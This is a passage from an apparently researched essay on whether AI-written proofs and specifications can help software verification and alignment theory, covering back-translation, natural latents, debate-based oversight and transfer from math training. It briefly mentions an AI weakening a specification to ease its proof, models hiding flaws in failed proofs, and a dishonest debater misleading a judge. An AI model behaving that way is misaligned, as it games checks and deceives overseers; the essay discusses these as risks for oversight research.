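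### Checking a specification without reading it

Customers still have to check that an AI-written specification matches what they wanted, and most of them can't read Lean. In back-translation, an AI system turns the specification back into English so that the customer can compare it with the original request. *claimcheck* (2026), which describes a tool based on this idea, traces the idea to researchers who noticed in 2022 that OpenAI's Codex was far better at translating Isabelle into English than English into Isabelle.

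*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) automates the comparison by translating the English back into a formula and checking whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, at least one of the translations is wrong, but the paper acknowledges that the specification may still be wrong when they match. For example, the first sorting specification translates into English as "the output is in increasing order", which translates back into the same formula, so the specification passes the check. A busy customer might also approve the English version, because it sounds like a description of sorting.

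The customer would probably notice the problem if a tool showed them that the specification accepts an empty list as the sorted version of [3, 1, 2]. AI systems can search for such counterexamples, which may help people more than a fluent paraphrase does. Back-translation also has a mixed record as an automatic check. In one comparison that *claimcheck* cites, it scored 0.65 out of 1 at judging whether Lean statements were faithful, while a rival method using the same model scored 0.85.

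Letting one AI system write both the specification and the proof is risky because the system can make the proof easier by weakening the specification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends special care here, including fuzzing the specification. Whoever approves the specification should also see any later changes to it.

Miranda thinks this division of labour will let people oversee AI systems that are much better at reasoning than they are. The verifier checks the proof, so a person only has to check the statement being proved. This works very well for Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state but hundreds of pages to prove. But a specification for a large program may take thousands of lines, and there may be no established statement to compare it with. People would still read less than if they had to check the proof, but they could easily miss a mistake in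 the specification.

### Whether specifications will become cheap too

Some of the work of writing specifications is already getting easier. AI systems can now translate a clear description of a small function into a formal language, and *Specula* (2026) describes agents that write specifications of system code without human help. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) calls the evidence that AI reduces the work of writing specifications "early but directional". It cites an experiment in which 91.7% of ratings for time saved by AI-written specifications fell in the top two categories. But these were ratings rather than measured hours, and the specifications were structured sentences, which are easier to write than formulas. ARIA, a British research funder, has supported tools for writing and auditing specifications.

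AI systems may nevertheless improve more slowly at writing specifications than at writing proofs. A proof checker can grade millions of attempts automatically, but nothing comparable can grade a specification. AI systems that write code can easily get feedback by running tests. In Lean, however, each test of a specification becomes a theorem that may be difficult to prove, as *AuXSpec* (2026) explains. The paper's remedy is to use conditions that a computer can simply run. That would make feedback easier to get, but somebody would still have to choose tests that reflect what users want.

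Deciding what a system should do is the part of the work least likely to disappear. As Galois puts it, "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." AI systems can help people decide by asking good questions, as TiCoder does, but they can't settle a conflict between two companies whose PDF readers treat the same file differently. These obstacles can shrink, though. Galois notes that people can specify compilers and kernels only because researchers spent half a century developing the tools to do it. If AI-assisted attacks made differences between PDF readers dangerous enough, the companies would also have a stronger reason to agree.

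So the limit looks temporary for small functions and for systems with a clear written standard. For browsers and document formats, it will probably last as long as the disagreements about what they should do. For deception, researchers first need a usable definition. Several observations would change this assessment:

| What to watch | Sign that the cost is falling | Sign of a lasting limit |
|---|---|---|
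| Agents that write their own specifications | They do as well as agents given a correct one | The gap of about ten points in *SWE-Proof* persists in stronger models |
| Specifications written from faulty code | Most are faithful to the requirement | Stronger models keep copying the code's mistakes |
| Time people spend reviewing each specification | It falls without more mistakes getting through | It stays the same or rises as AI systems write longer specifications |
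| The kinds of software that engineers verify | Browsers and document readers join the list | The list is still compilers, kernels, parsers and cryptography |

Repeating SafeDocs with current AI systems would be a particularly good test. The systems could draft a new specification and collect thousands of files that PDF readers interpret differently. If the makers of those readers then agreed on how to treat the files, that would show the specification had been missing mostly because it took too much work to write. If they still disagreed after seeing the files, making specifications easier to draft would not be enough.

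## Whether cheap proofs would help alignment theory

Alignment theorists try to define properties such as honesty precisely and prove things about them, for instance that a certain way of training an AI system will make it tell the truth. The field is small, and a single proof can take months. If AI systems could write these proofs in an afternoon, theorists might learn enough to make advanced AI safe, which would be worth far more than verified software.

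Yudhister Kumar made this case on LessWrong in May 2026. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI will probably be nearly superhuman at mathematics by the first quarter of 2027.
2. AI is improving at mathematics much faster than at doing AI research on its own.
3. So there will probably be a period in which people get better at verifying and understanding AI systems faster than those systems get better at AI research.
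4. What people gain from this period depends on how well they can write specifications, get useful proofs out of the models, and build institutions that turn money into results.
5. Almost nobody is building tools that could turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics that is useful for safety.

Kumar adds that guarantees are most valuable if alignment turns out to be hard. If it is easy, the methods AI companies already use may be good enough.

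The third step is the weakest. The first two are about proving theorems and automating research, but the third is about understanding AI systems, and a faster prover speeds that up only if a lack of proofs is holding researchers back.

### The timing

Kumar expects that by the end of March 2027 an OpenAI model will find proofs for almost any well-specified mathematical problem more efficiently than anyone except perhaps a single expert. This looks more plausible now than it did at the start of 2026. In February, OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of problems that leading mathematicians had already solved. OpenAI thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, and it gave up on another after experts examined it (*First Proof submissions*, 2026).

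By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the key was telling the model not to give up. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a mathematician used Anthropic's Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the Fields medallist Stephen Smale included in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century.

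As of early October 2026, the forecast seems roughly on track. GPT-6 Astra's low score on the open Erdős problems doesn't contradict it, because the forecast compares AI with people, who had solved none of them.

For the second step, Kumar cites the forecasting group AI Futures, whose median forecasts were June 2028 for an automated coder and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. If all these dates are right, the period will last between 15 and 21 months. That is enough time to prove many theorems but not much time to found a new branch of mathematics. The period could be much shorter, since a median date leaves a 50% chance that the event comes sooner.

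### Whether safety needs theory more than capability does

Kumar's argument also requires that better theory help safety more than capability. One reason to expect this, raised in the discussion under his post, is that developers can make AI systems more capable by trial and error, while a safety method for a very powerful system has to work every time. Theory has contributed little to deep learning in the past twenty years. The one exception mentioned there is muP, a method for choosing the training settings of a large network by experimenting on a small one.

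An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose one idea in 100 works. A developer who can test 200 ideas has an 87% chance of finding one that works, while someone who gets a single attempt has a 1% chance. If better theory raises the success rate to one idea in two, the developer's chance rises from 87% to nearly 100%, while the other person's rises from 1% to 50%.

However, the developer also succeeds much sooner, after two attempts on average instead of 100. Any argument that theory helps safety more than capability has to count the harm of dangerous capabilities arriving earlier. So the intuition gives a good reason to think that safety needs theory, but a weaker one to think that theory favours safety.

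A commenter on Kumar's post suspects that much of this theory just hasn't helped capability yet. Singular learning theory, which studies how neural networks develop during training, might lead to faster training methods if completed. A full theory of the structures that networks use to make predictions might show developers why a model fails at some task, so that they could fix it.

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises a similar problem with AI systems that help with concepts instead of proofs. Current systems reason badly about questions with no checkable answer, and fixing this would speed up both alignment research and AI research in general. According to the post, people also probably couldn't trust an AI system's alignment research. Proofs mostly avoid the problem of trust, because a kernel can check them. But if theorists need new concepts more than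 proofs, the most useful kind of AI help is also the kind most likely to speed up AI research in general.

### The shortage of well-defined problems

Kaarel, another commenter, made the most damaging objection to Kumar's argument. Kaarel thinks that most of the work of solving almost any scientific or philosophical problem is turning it into a well-defined mathematical one. Even economists and physicists have very few precise mathematical problems whose solutions would excite them. Kaarel knows of basically none whose solution would help much with the risks of advanced AI, though a single important one would be enough.

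People have long looked for such problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, tried between about 2012 and 2014 to interest mathematicians in alignment, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, and later mostly gave up hope of solving the technical problems of alignment in time. Another commenter there thinks many of the field's problems are ill-defined or too hard.

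Counterlogicals are an example of an ill-defined problem. An AI system choosing between two actions may need to work out what would happen if its program returned a different answer from the one it will return. Since the program's answer is a mathematical fact, this means working out what would be true if a false mathematical statement were true. In ordinary logic everything follows from a false statement, so the problem needs another kind of answer. Philosophers would have to decide what properties a good answer should have before there was anything for a prover to prove.

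Kumar replied that a community can learn from proofs before it has a complete specification. Cryptographers rely on unproved assumptions and decide which ones to trust by combining partial proofs with intuition and other evidence. He expects other fields to benefit in the same way if precise questions become easy to answer. Game theorists could compute the equilibria of far more games, and moral philosophers could quickly test what their theories imply.

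Automated provers could well help theorists test definitions. For example, if a theorist defines deception in terms of what a system believes, a prover might show that any system without beliefs counts as honest, however badly it misleads people. The theorist would learn in minutes that the definition needs work, but somebody would still have to think of a better one.

Kumar accepts that some problems are closer to being formalized than others, with software at the easy end and properties of minds at the hard end. He thinks people should build tools for the problems in between, such as how to break a neural network down into understandable circuits. That may be difficult, because compact proofs about even tiny networks take a lot of computation to check. He also says that formalizing properties of minds may be central to solving alignment in full. This concedes a good deal to Kaarel, because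 making proofs easier to produce would then help least with what may be the most important part of alignment.

A third commenter pointed out that an AI system might be superhuman at proving theorems and still poor at inventing concepts. The difference would be hard to notice until people solved problems that the AI had failed to solve. This commenter thinks alignment needs conceptual insight more than additional guarantees. Kumar agreed, but he expects insight to come faster when testing a definition takes almost no effort.

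Mathematicians recognise the same difficulty in their own work. According to the First Proof mathematicians, most modern research consists of working out what the question is (reported in Anthropic, 2026).

### Preparing the questions in advance

If good questions are scarce, theorists could start writing them before the provers arrive, as lunatic_at_large (2024) advised in the LessWrong post *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*. The author, an undergraduate, expected models to write near-superhuman proofs in Lean within months. For a time, the author predicted, AI would solve hard problems on demand but still be fairly bad at long-term planning, so people's skill at asking questions would limit research. The author estimated that theorists had two or three months to prepare, which was probably more than a year too short.

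The post recommended that researchers agree on formal definitions for every field that alignment theory uses, and that each of them prepare a list of 100 to 1,000 questions for when a strong prover came out. It also insisted on formal proofs, because models that couldn't solve a problem tended to hide the flaws in their attempts.

When somebody later asked to see the question bank, lunatic_at_large answered that it didn't exist because the language for asking the questions didn't exist. Lean users hadn't formalized most of the objects involved, including Nash equilibria, computational complexity and networks of probabilities. The student started a project to formalize them, but it soon became too large for one person.

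AI has since made the lists easier to produce. Math for AI Safety, a public collection announced in the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, began when Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems while a mathematician was writing a survey. The problems are sorted into eight research agendas. The collection partly provides the question bank, but it doesn't answer Kaarel's objection.

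### The natural latents conjecture

The clearest case of AI proving something alignment researchers wanted is a theorem about natural latents. Natural latents are part of research into when two minds, such as a person and an AI system, will use the same concepts to describe the world.

Suppose two copies of a book contain different misprints, made independently. The original text is a natural latent of the two copies because it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy, at least approximately. Mediation means that for someone who knows the text, the misprints in one copy don't help predict those in the other. Redundancy means that either copy alone is enough to work out the text.

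A stochastic natural latent may also contain randomness, for example the text plus the result of a coin flip. A deterministic one may not, which makes it easier to work with. The conjecture was that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a reasonably good deterministic one exists too. For two observed variables X and Y, the errors of a stochastic latent V and a deterministic latent Γ are:

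```
S(V) = I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)
T(Γ) = I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y)
```

Here I(X;Y|V) is the information X and Y still share once V is known, and H(Γ|X) is the uncertainty about Γ that remains once X is known. Adding the result of a coin flip to the text leaves S unchanged but adds two bits to T, since the result can't be inferred from either copy of the book. The conjecture holds if there is a single number C such that, for every X and Y, some Γ satisfies T(Γ) ≤ C × S(V) for every V.

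Researchers wanted this result well before AI proved it. *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for settling the question. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. They thought C could be as low as 9.

The proof was wrong. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe spending about 20 hours working through it before they found a fatal flaw, and several more days confirming the flaw. That October, Lorell (2025) acknowledged the mistake in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* and rescued part of the argument by measuring errors differently.

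In August 2026, Lorell published a Lean proof of the conjecture with C = 1771 in *Redux* (Lorell, 2026). He had obtained it after about a month of experimenting with language models. Another researcher had already written a separate formal version of the conjecture without AI. He adapted Lorell's proof to his version and checked it with comparator, so he didn't have to trust anything the AI had written. The flawed proof of 2025 had stood for nearly two months before anybody found the error.

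A constant of 1771 is too large for many purposes. If S is 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees only that some Γ has an error of at most 1.771 bits. This is useless when X and Y are single bits, because a Γ that never varies already has an error of at most one bit. Others used AI to reduce the constant to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to 0.096 bits. The best possible constant is probably close to 2. Lorell's tests suggested about 1.838, and somebody later reported that it must be at least 1.948.

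The work took time and effort. Another researcher spent about two weeks prompting Fable to prove the conjecture and a further week trying to formalise the result in Lean, then gave up after the model had found and repaired flaws dozens of times. Lorell called his proof "not suitable for even impolite human company" and hadn't studied it closely. He expects a proof with a constant near the true value to explain much more about the problem than one with a constant of 500. So far the researchers have learned from AI that their conjecture is true, but not much about why.

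AI did contribute some insight in the discussion that followed. A researcher wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent would have no more mediation error than the stochastic one. Somebody posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, in which X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent, V, reveals X with a probability of 1% and otherwise reveals nothing, so its redundancy error is about 0.0047 bits. A deterministic latent, Γ, that never varies would have slightly more mediation error than V, and any other Γ has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, 100 times V's. Lowering the 1% can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

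Claude also explained that the conjecture failed because a stochastic latent can mix two strategies at random, while a deterministic one is limited to a single strategy. The researcher accepted this and began work on a weaker conjecture. This is the kind of quick test that Kumar hopes for, although the researcher had already stated the question in precise mathematics.

One of the people who worked on the theorem doubted that it was particularly important for the wider study of natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell evidently disagreed in 2025. Even if they were right, the theorem is a long way from a guarantee about any real AI system.

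### Proofs about supervising stronger systems

Scalable oversight may offer more important questions. It covers methods for supervising, usually with help from other AI systems, an AI system that is better than people at the task. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the honest side has the advantage.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how debate can go wrong. When he worked at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed one flaw in the rules after another until she reached one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something seemed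 wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out.

Irving says that this problem is easy to express as a mathematical model and that nobody has a good solution. Also, nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that existing oversight methods would keep working for superintelligent systems. Irving's problem is closer than natural latents to what Kaarel was asking for, since a solution could directly change how companies train their models. But it isn't ready to hand to a prover, because somebody first has to invent a form of debate that might work.

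Irving and others founded Resolution, a non-profit, in 2026 to work on such problems with heavy use of AI. It aims to prove that certain training methods would make the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low, given enough training and data. It expects to prove this only under simplifying assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves. For example, an honest strategy might win every debate in theory, but training might never find it. Resolution therefore plans to test its theorems with experiments.

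Resolution also responds to the objection that AI lacks judgement. It agrees that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that the best human researchers are still better at this than AI. But it expects proofs to help people discard bad ideas, so that they can safely run more automated research in parallel. It isn't confident that this will work in time.

Kumar's complaint that almost nobody was building such things was soon out of date. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy.

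In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the researchers joining Resolution welcomed the chance to work on theory there but worried about automation research that might make AI more capable in general. Their best guess is that Resolution will avoid such research and concentrate on using existing models well. That would remove much of the dual-use problem, because using an existing model to settle a conjecture doesn't make the model more capable. The theorems could still help AI developers, so Resolution also plans to review its work for dual use before publishing it.

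## Whether training on mathematics improves general reasoning

Training a model to prove theorems may also make it better at science, planning or programming, whereas using an existing model to prove them would not. This effect is called transfer, and it is the τ in the formula for differential safety value.

Experiments on transfer have used three kinds of training, and a result for one may not hold for the others:

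- **Problems with a final answer.** The model solves a problem in ordinary language, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. The program doesn't check the reasoning.
- **Formal proofs.** A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle checks the model's proof.
- **Formal logic.** The model works out what follows from a short list of facts and rules, such as "Alex is an engineer" and "every engineer has access", and a logic solver checks the steps.

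Theorem provers learn mainly from formal proofs, but the most detailed experiments on transfer use problems with a final answer.

### An audit of more than 20 models

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that do well on mathematics, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Four of the twelve tests were on mathematics. Four required reasoning about science, programming, planning and medicine. The last four were tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

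To measure transfer, the researchers defined a Transferability Index:

```
relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

index for a group of tests =
    100 × (average relative gain in that group)
        / (average relative gain in mathematics)
```

Suppose training raises a mathematics score from 40 to 60, a relative gain of 50%, and a science score from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%. The index for science is then 20%. If the science score had fallen, the index would be negative.

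Huan and colleagues list a transferability index for 15 trained models. The index is positive for 14 of them on the other reasoning tests, but negative for ten of them on tests that need little reasoning. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that most models fail to transfer their gains to other fields.

The training method predicted these losses better than a model's size or family did. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually from a stronger model, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. All nine fine-tuned models had a negative index on the tests that need little reasoning, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had almost the same two indices (15.8% and −6.8%) as the fine-tuned model LIMO-32B (16.8% and −6.7%).

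The index can also be badly misleading when a model starts with very low scores. On the four tests that need little reasoning, the smallest model trained by reinforcement learning got worse on two and improved by one percentage point on each of the others. Yet its index for these tests is 104.5%, which seems to mean that its gains transferred completely. One of the improvements, from 0.3% to 1.3%, counts as a relative gain of 333%.

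### The same problems with two training methods

The models in the audit differed in many ways besides their training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights that had been trained to predict text but not to answer questions, and trained copies of it on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each problem. They fine-tuned two others on correct solutions from a larger model, one on solutions with long reasoning and the other on more direct answers.

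| Test (score in %) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on long reasoning | Fine-tuning on direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| Mathematics: AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics: MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| Mathematics: OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Science: GPQA | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
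| Programming: LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Planning: ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Medicine: HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Questions about a passage: CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Common sense about time: MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| Following instructions: IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Spotting false claims: HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

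Reinforcement learning improved all twelve scores, while both kinds of fine-tuning improved the same five and lowered the other seven. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone added about 11 points in programming, the result that matters most for the risk of dangerous capabilities.

The paper reports an index of 79.6% for the reinforcement-learning model on the other reasoning tests. Applying the formula to the published scores for this report gives about 84%, because the model's average relative gain was 148% on those tests and 176% in mathematics. The printed figure matches a different calculation, which divides the average gains in percentage points (20.8 by 26.2). The same row of the paper also gives the average of the four scores as 60.0, but the correct average is 51.0.

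A larger problem is that the 84% depends almost entirely on ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the index falls to about 15%, or 36% if the gains are in percentage points. The low starting score probably doesn't reflect an inability to plan, because the researchers used only multiple-choice questions, and random guessing would score 12.5% even with eight options. The untrained model may not have answered in the required format. Both fine-tuned models also scored nearly 70% on ACPBench, although they got worse at programming and medicine.

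Much the same is true of the tests that need little reasoning. Their index is 29%, but it falls to about 5% without CoQA, on which the untrained model scored only 10%. Fine-tuning on direct answers produced an index of 741.5% on the other reasoning tests, because that model improved so little at mathematics that its gain on ACPBench looks very large by comparison. Without ACPBench, its index is −25%.

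None of these percentages is an estimate of τ, because the index compares test scores and τ compares months of progress. Nobody knows how many months of general AI progress a ten-point gain on a science test represents.

### Forgetting, or answering in the wrong form

Huan and colleagues think fine-tuned models often forget general skills. They measured how much training changed a model's choice of words by checking how highly the original model had ranked each word in the trained model's answers. The average change in rank was 0.98 after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after fine-tuning on direct answers. This difference is plausible, since training a model on its own attempts requires less change in style than training it to copy another model.

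In one example, a user asks for a resignation email and wants the request repeated word for word first. The model trained with reinforcement learning does this, but the model fine-tuned on long reasoning begins "Okay, so I need to write an email" and deliberates for thousands of words about what the user meant.

The model in the example may still know how to write an email. Qwen's general-purpose version of Qwen3-14B can either reason at length or answer directly, using the same weights. In the researchers' tests, switching on long reasoning lowered its score for following instructions from 90.5% to 42.9%, and for spotting false claims from 70.7% to 5.5%. Forgetting can't explain these drops, because a user can reverse them by changing the setting. The model fine-tuned on long reasoning had scores very similar to these lower ones, so it may have kept many of its skills but thought aloud when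 the tests expected a short answer. This explanation works less well for the model fine-tuned on direct answers, which lost nearly as much on the same two tests.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was also 50 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning usually needs a higher rate, but this difference could have caused some of the damage.

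### What a few hundred examples can do

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of training models on mathematics and related subjects:

| Training | Effect on tests outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Further training on mathematical text | One model improved on six of eight tests, another on four |
| Fine-tuning on questions from mathematics, science and engineering | Four scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same |
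| Fine-tuning on short solutions | Six of eight scores fell in each of two models |
| Fine-tuning on long solutions | One model improved on all six tests, another on five |
| Reinforcement learning | Most scores rose, with a few falls |

The paper's text reports that, for short solutions, scores declined on seven tests for one model and all eight for the other, but its table shows declines on six for each.

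The result for long solutions is surprising because it took so little training. LIMO is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model already trained to hold conversations, fine-tuned on only 817 mathematics problems. It improved on every test outside mathematics, rising from 26.4% to 44.5% on a set of logic puzzles. Its answers also became much longer, growing from an average of 443 tokens to 3,990 on science questions.

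The training probably taught the model to use skills it already had, by reasoning for longer and checking its work, since so few problems can hardly have taught it much about logic. Zhou and colleagues tested this with s1.1, a similar model trained mostly on mathematics. They had another model shorten the solutions to about 420 tokens and repeated the training. The model trained on the shortened solutions did worse than the original Qwen model on five of the six tests.

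This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning causes losses, because the two papers tested different things. Both found that LIMO improved in science and programming, but only Huan and colleagues measured skills such as following instructions, which got slightly worse. The two teams disagree more about the size of the gains. On the same science test, Huan and colleagues report that LIMO raised the original model's score from 40.4% to 62.3%, while Zhou and colleagues report a rise from 50.0% to 55.1%. The first gain is more than four times the second, although both teams tested the same two models. The way researchers run a test can therefore change scores by as much as the transfer they are trying to measure.

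### Learning to reason or learning to answer questions

Reinforcement learning on mathematics also produced large gains in Zhou and colleagues' tests. One 32-billion-weight model improved from 54.8% to 63.9% on logical reading comprehension, from 79.7% to 92.2% on school science and from 79.8% to 91.4% on programming. Longer reasoning doesn't explain all of these gains, because the model's programming answers became less than half as long.

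But this model, like the one in the controlled experiment, started without training in answering questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was made from the same starting model with ordinary training for conversation, scored 65.4%, 93.3% and 87.2% on the same three tests. So reinforcement learning on mathematics did about as well as ordinary training on two of the tests and somewhat better on the programming test. Much of the apparent transfer may be the model learning to give usable answers, which almost any question-and-answer training could have taught it.

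In the controlled experiment, the general-purpose version of Qwen3-14B, answering directly, scored 64.3% on ACPBench, almost the same as the reinforcement-learning model. The jump from 10.7% is therefore even less likely to have come from mathematics. In science, however, the reinforcement-learning model scored 57.7% and the general-purpose version 50.8%, so mathematics may have taught it something that ordinary training did not.

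Commercial developers give their models both kinds of training, so the relevant comparison is between a model with its usual training and the same model with extra mathematics. LIMO comes closest to this comparison. Its gains are evidence of transfer, but they probably came from the model learning to reason at length, which a model needs to learn only once.

Mathematics may not be unusual in this respect. Zhou and colleagues also tried three popular training datasets covering programming, logic and general knowledge. Each improved results on a few tests, but none improved reasoning broadly.

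### Graders trained on formal proofs

Training on formal proofs could transfer better to other subjects than training that checks only the final answer, because a proof assistant checks every step. But it could also transfer worse, because a Lean proof looks nothing like a medical question or a business plan.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They trained process reward models, which grade each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. The training data contained 40,000 steps written by language models, half of them wrong. Half the steps came from logic problems, which a solver called Z3 checked, and half from proofs in Isabelle.

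To test a grader, the researchers had a model write seven solutions to each problem in ordinary language and had the grader choose the best one. A grader based on Llama 3.1 8B chose better after the training, even on tasks unlike its training data. On three kinds of puzzle (timetables, shuffled objects and sorting words), the average score rose from 74.0% to 80.0%. In one example, somebody had seen Sarah at work from 11 am to 2 pm, but the model concluded in one solution that she could have visited an art show during those hours. The grader scored this step 0.94 out of 1 for correctness before the training and 0.06 after it.

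Kamoi and colleagues also trained graders on each half of the data separately. The average score over five tests was 75.3% without training, 79.4% after training on logic, 80.4% after training on Isabelle proofs and 80.8% after training on both. So training on formal proofs alone improved performance on ordinary-language tasks. The proofs were simple, since they only checked answers to word problems of about primary-school level.

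The gains were much smaller for other models. A grader based on Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 69.7% to 70.7% on the three puzzles. One based on Qwen 3 4B, a newer and stronger model, improved from 86.5% to 87.2% on the five tests. The training also sometimes made graders too strict. One gave a low score to a step that rounded 5.444... to 5.44, which did not harm the solution.

These experiments show that formal proofs can improve a grader, but not that they would improve a model that has to find solutions. The grader's output is always "correct" or "incorrect", whatever the subject, and Kamoi and colleagues think this is why its skill transfers so easily. They cite earlier work in which researchers trained a language model to write formal logic. That skill transferred poorly until the researchers translated the logic into ordinary language and changed the training method to reduce forgetting.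 A model that learns to write Lean proofs may have the same difficulty.

A grader that catches mistakes can also help people supervise AI systems, so this kind of transfer has a safety benefit as well as a drawback.

### Reasoning with a logic checker

A model told that Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie may conclude that Diana beat Bob. This doesn't follow. If Alice scored 10, Bob 9, Diana 2 and Charlie 1, all three conditions hold, but Bob beat Diana. A logic solver can find such counterexamples automatically.

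Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, trained models to call a checker as they reason. The model writes a step in ordinary language, translates it into code and reads the checker's result before it continues. The researchers had found that even when a model reached the right answer, the checker could disprove 39.3% of its steps.

A 7-billion-weight model trained with a checker averaged 51.9% on six tests of logic, mathematics and science, compared with 37.0% for a model trained on the same problems without the checks. This is weaker evidence of transfer from formal logic than it appears, because the first model could also use the checker during the tests. The difference in scores therefore reflects the value of the tool as well as any improvement in the model's own reasoning.

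The second model was also a weak baseline. It was trained without the checks and scored lower than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary conversational version of the same model, which averaged 43.7%. The new method's gain was 14.9 points over the second model and 8.2 points over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

An early version of the method made models worse at mathematics. It required a formal check after every part of the solution, and models began to guess results, such as the sum of two numbers, and check them with the solver instead of calculating them. Cao and colleagues fixed this by letting the model calculate normally and use formal checks where they helped. Too much emphasis on formal proof can therefore damage other skills.

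*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes Proof-R1, a method that also rewards a model for valid steps. For each step, the model states the facts it uses and the conclusion it draws. A solver then checks whether the facts could be true and the conclusion false. If that is impossible, the step is valid, and later steps can build on it. The model receives credit for a correct final answer only on steps that helped support it.

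After a model was trained on one collection of logic problems, its accuracy on two others rose, from 88.9% to 90.9% on FOLIO and from 80.9% to 94.9% on ProofWriter. On FOLIO, the share of its steps that passed the solver's check rose more than accuracy did, from 64.5% to 82.6%, even though some FOLIO problems need rules about "all" and "some" that the training had left out.

This is transfer from one kind of logic problem to another. The problems also gave the premises in formal notation alongside the ordinary sentences, so the model did not have to interpret vague language. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out ambiguity and unstated background knowledge. A model has to deal with both when it plans an experiment or runs a business, so the results provide little evidence about such tasks.

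### The experiment with Lean

None of these five papers tests how adding Lean proofs to a general model's training, or removing them, affects its other skills. That experiment would come much closer to measuring τ.

A test of whether training on mathematics improves general reasoning would need at least three copies of a model that already reasons well. The first would get extra training on Lean proofs, the second the same amount on mathematics problems with final answers, and the third the same amount on programming. Researchers would then test all three, without a checker, on tasks unrelated to mathematics.

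The second and third copies are necessary because a developer that gives up Lean training will use its computers for other training. Suppose Lean training adds four points to a model's score on science questions, but the same amount of training on programming adds five. Lean training then improves the model's science score, but leaves it one point lower than programming would have. If the alternative is ordinary training, and that adds only one point, choosing Lean speeds up progress in general capability.

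### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion weights, and most have 14 billion or fewer. The strongest provers of 2026 are frontier models, meaning the most capable general systems available. There are good reasons to expect less transfer in them:

- They already reason at length and know how to answer a test question, so they can't gain much from learning either habit.
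- They often start with high scores, which leaves less room for improvement.
- Their developers train them on many subjects, so extra mathematics may teach them less that is new.

The grader experiments fit this expectation, since the stronger starting models improved less. Fine-tuning also seems to do less damage to larger models. In Huan and colleagues' audit, the index for s1.1 on tests that need little reasoning was −166% for the version with 7 billion weights and −37% for the one with 32 billion.

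But transfer could also be larger in frontier models. The controlled experiment used only 140 rounds of reinforcement learning updates, and commercial developers can run far more. A short run may mostly bring out skills that a model already has. Longer training on research-level problems might teach it new skills that would be useful well outside mathematics, such as keeping track of a long argument or noticing that an approach has failed.

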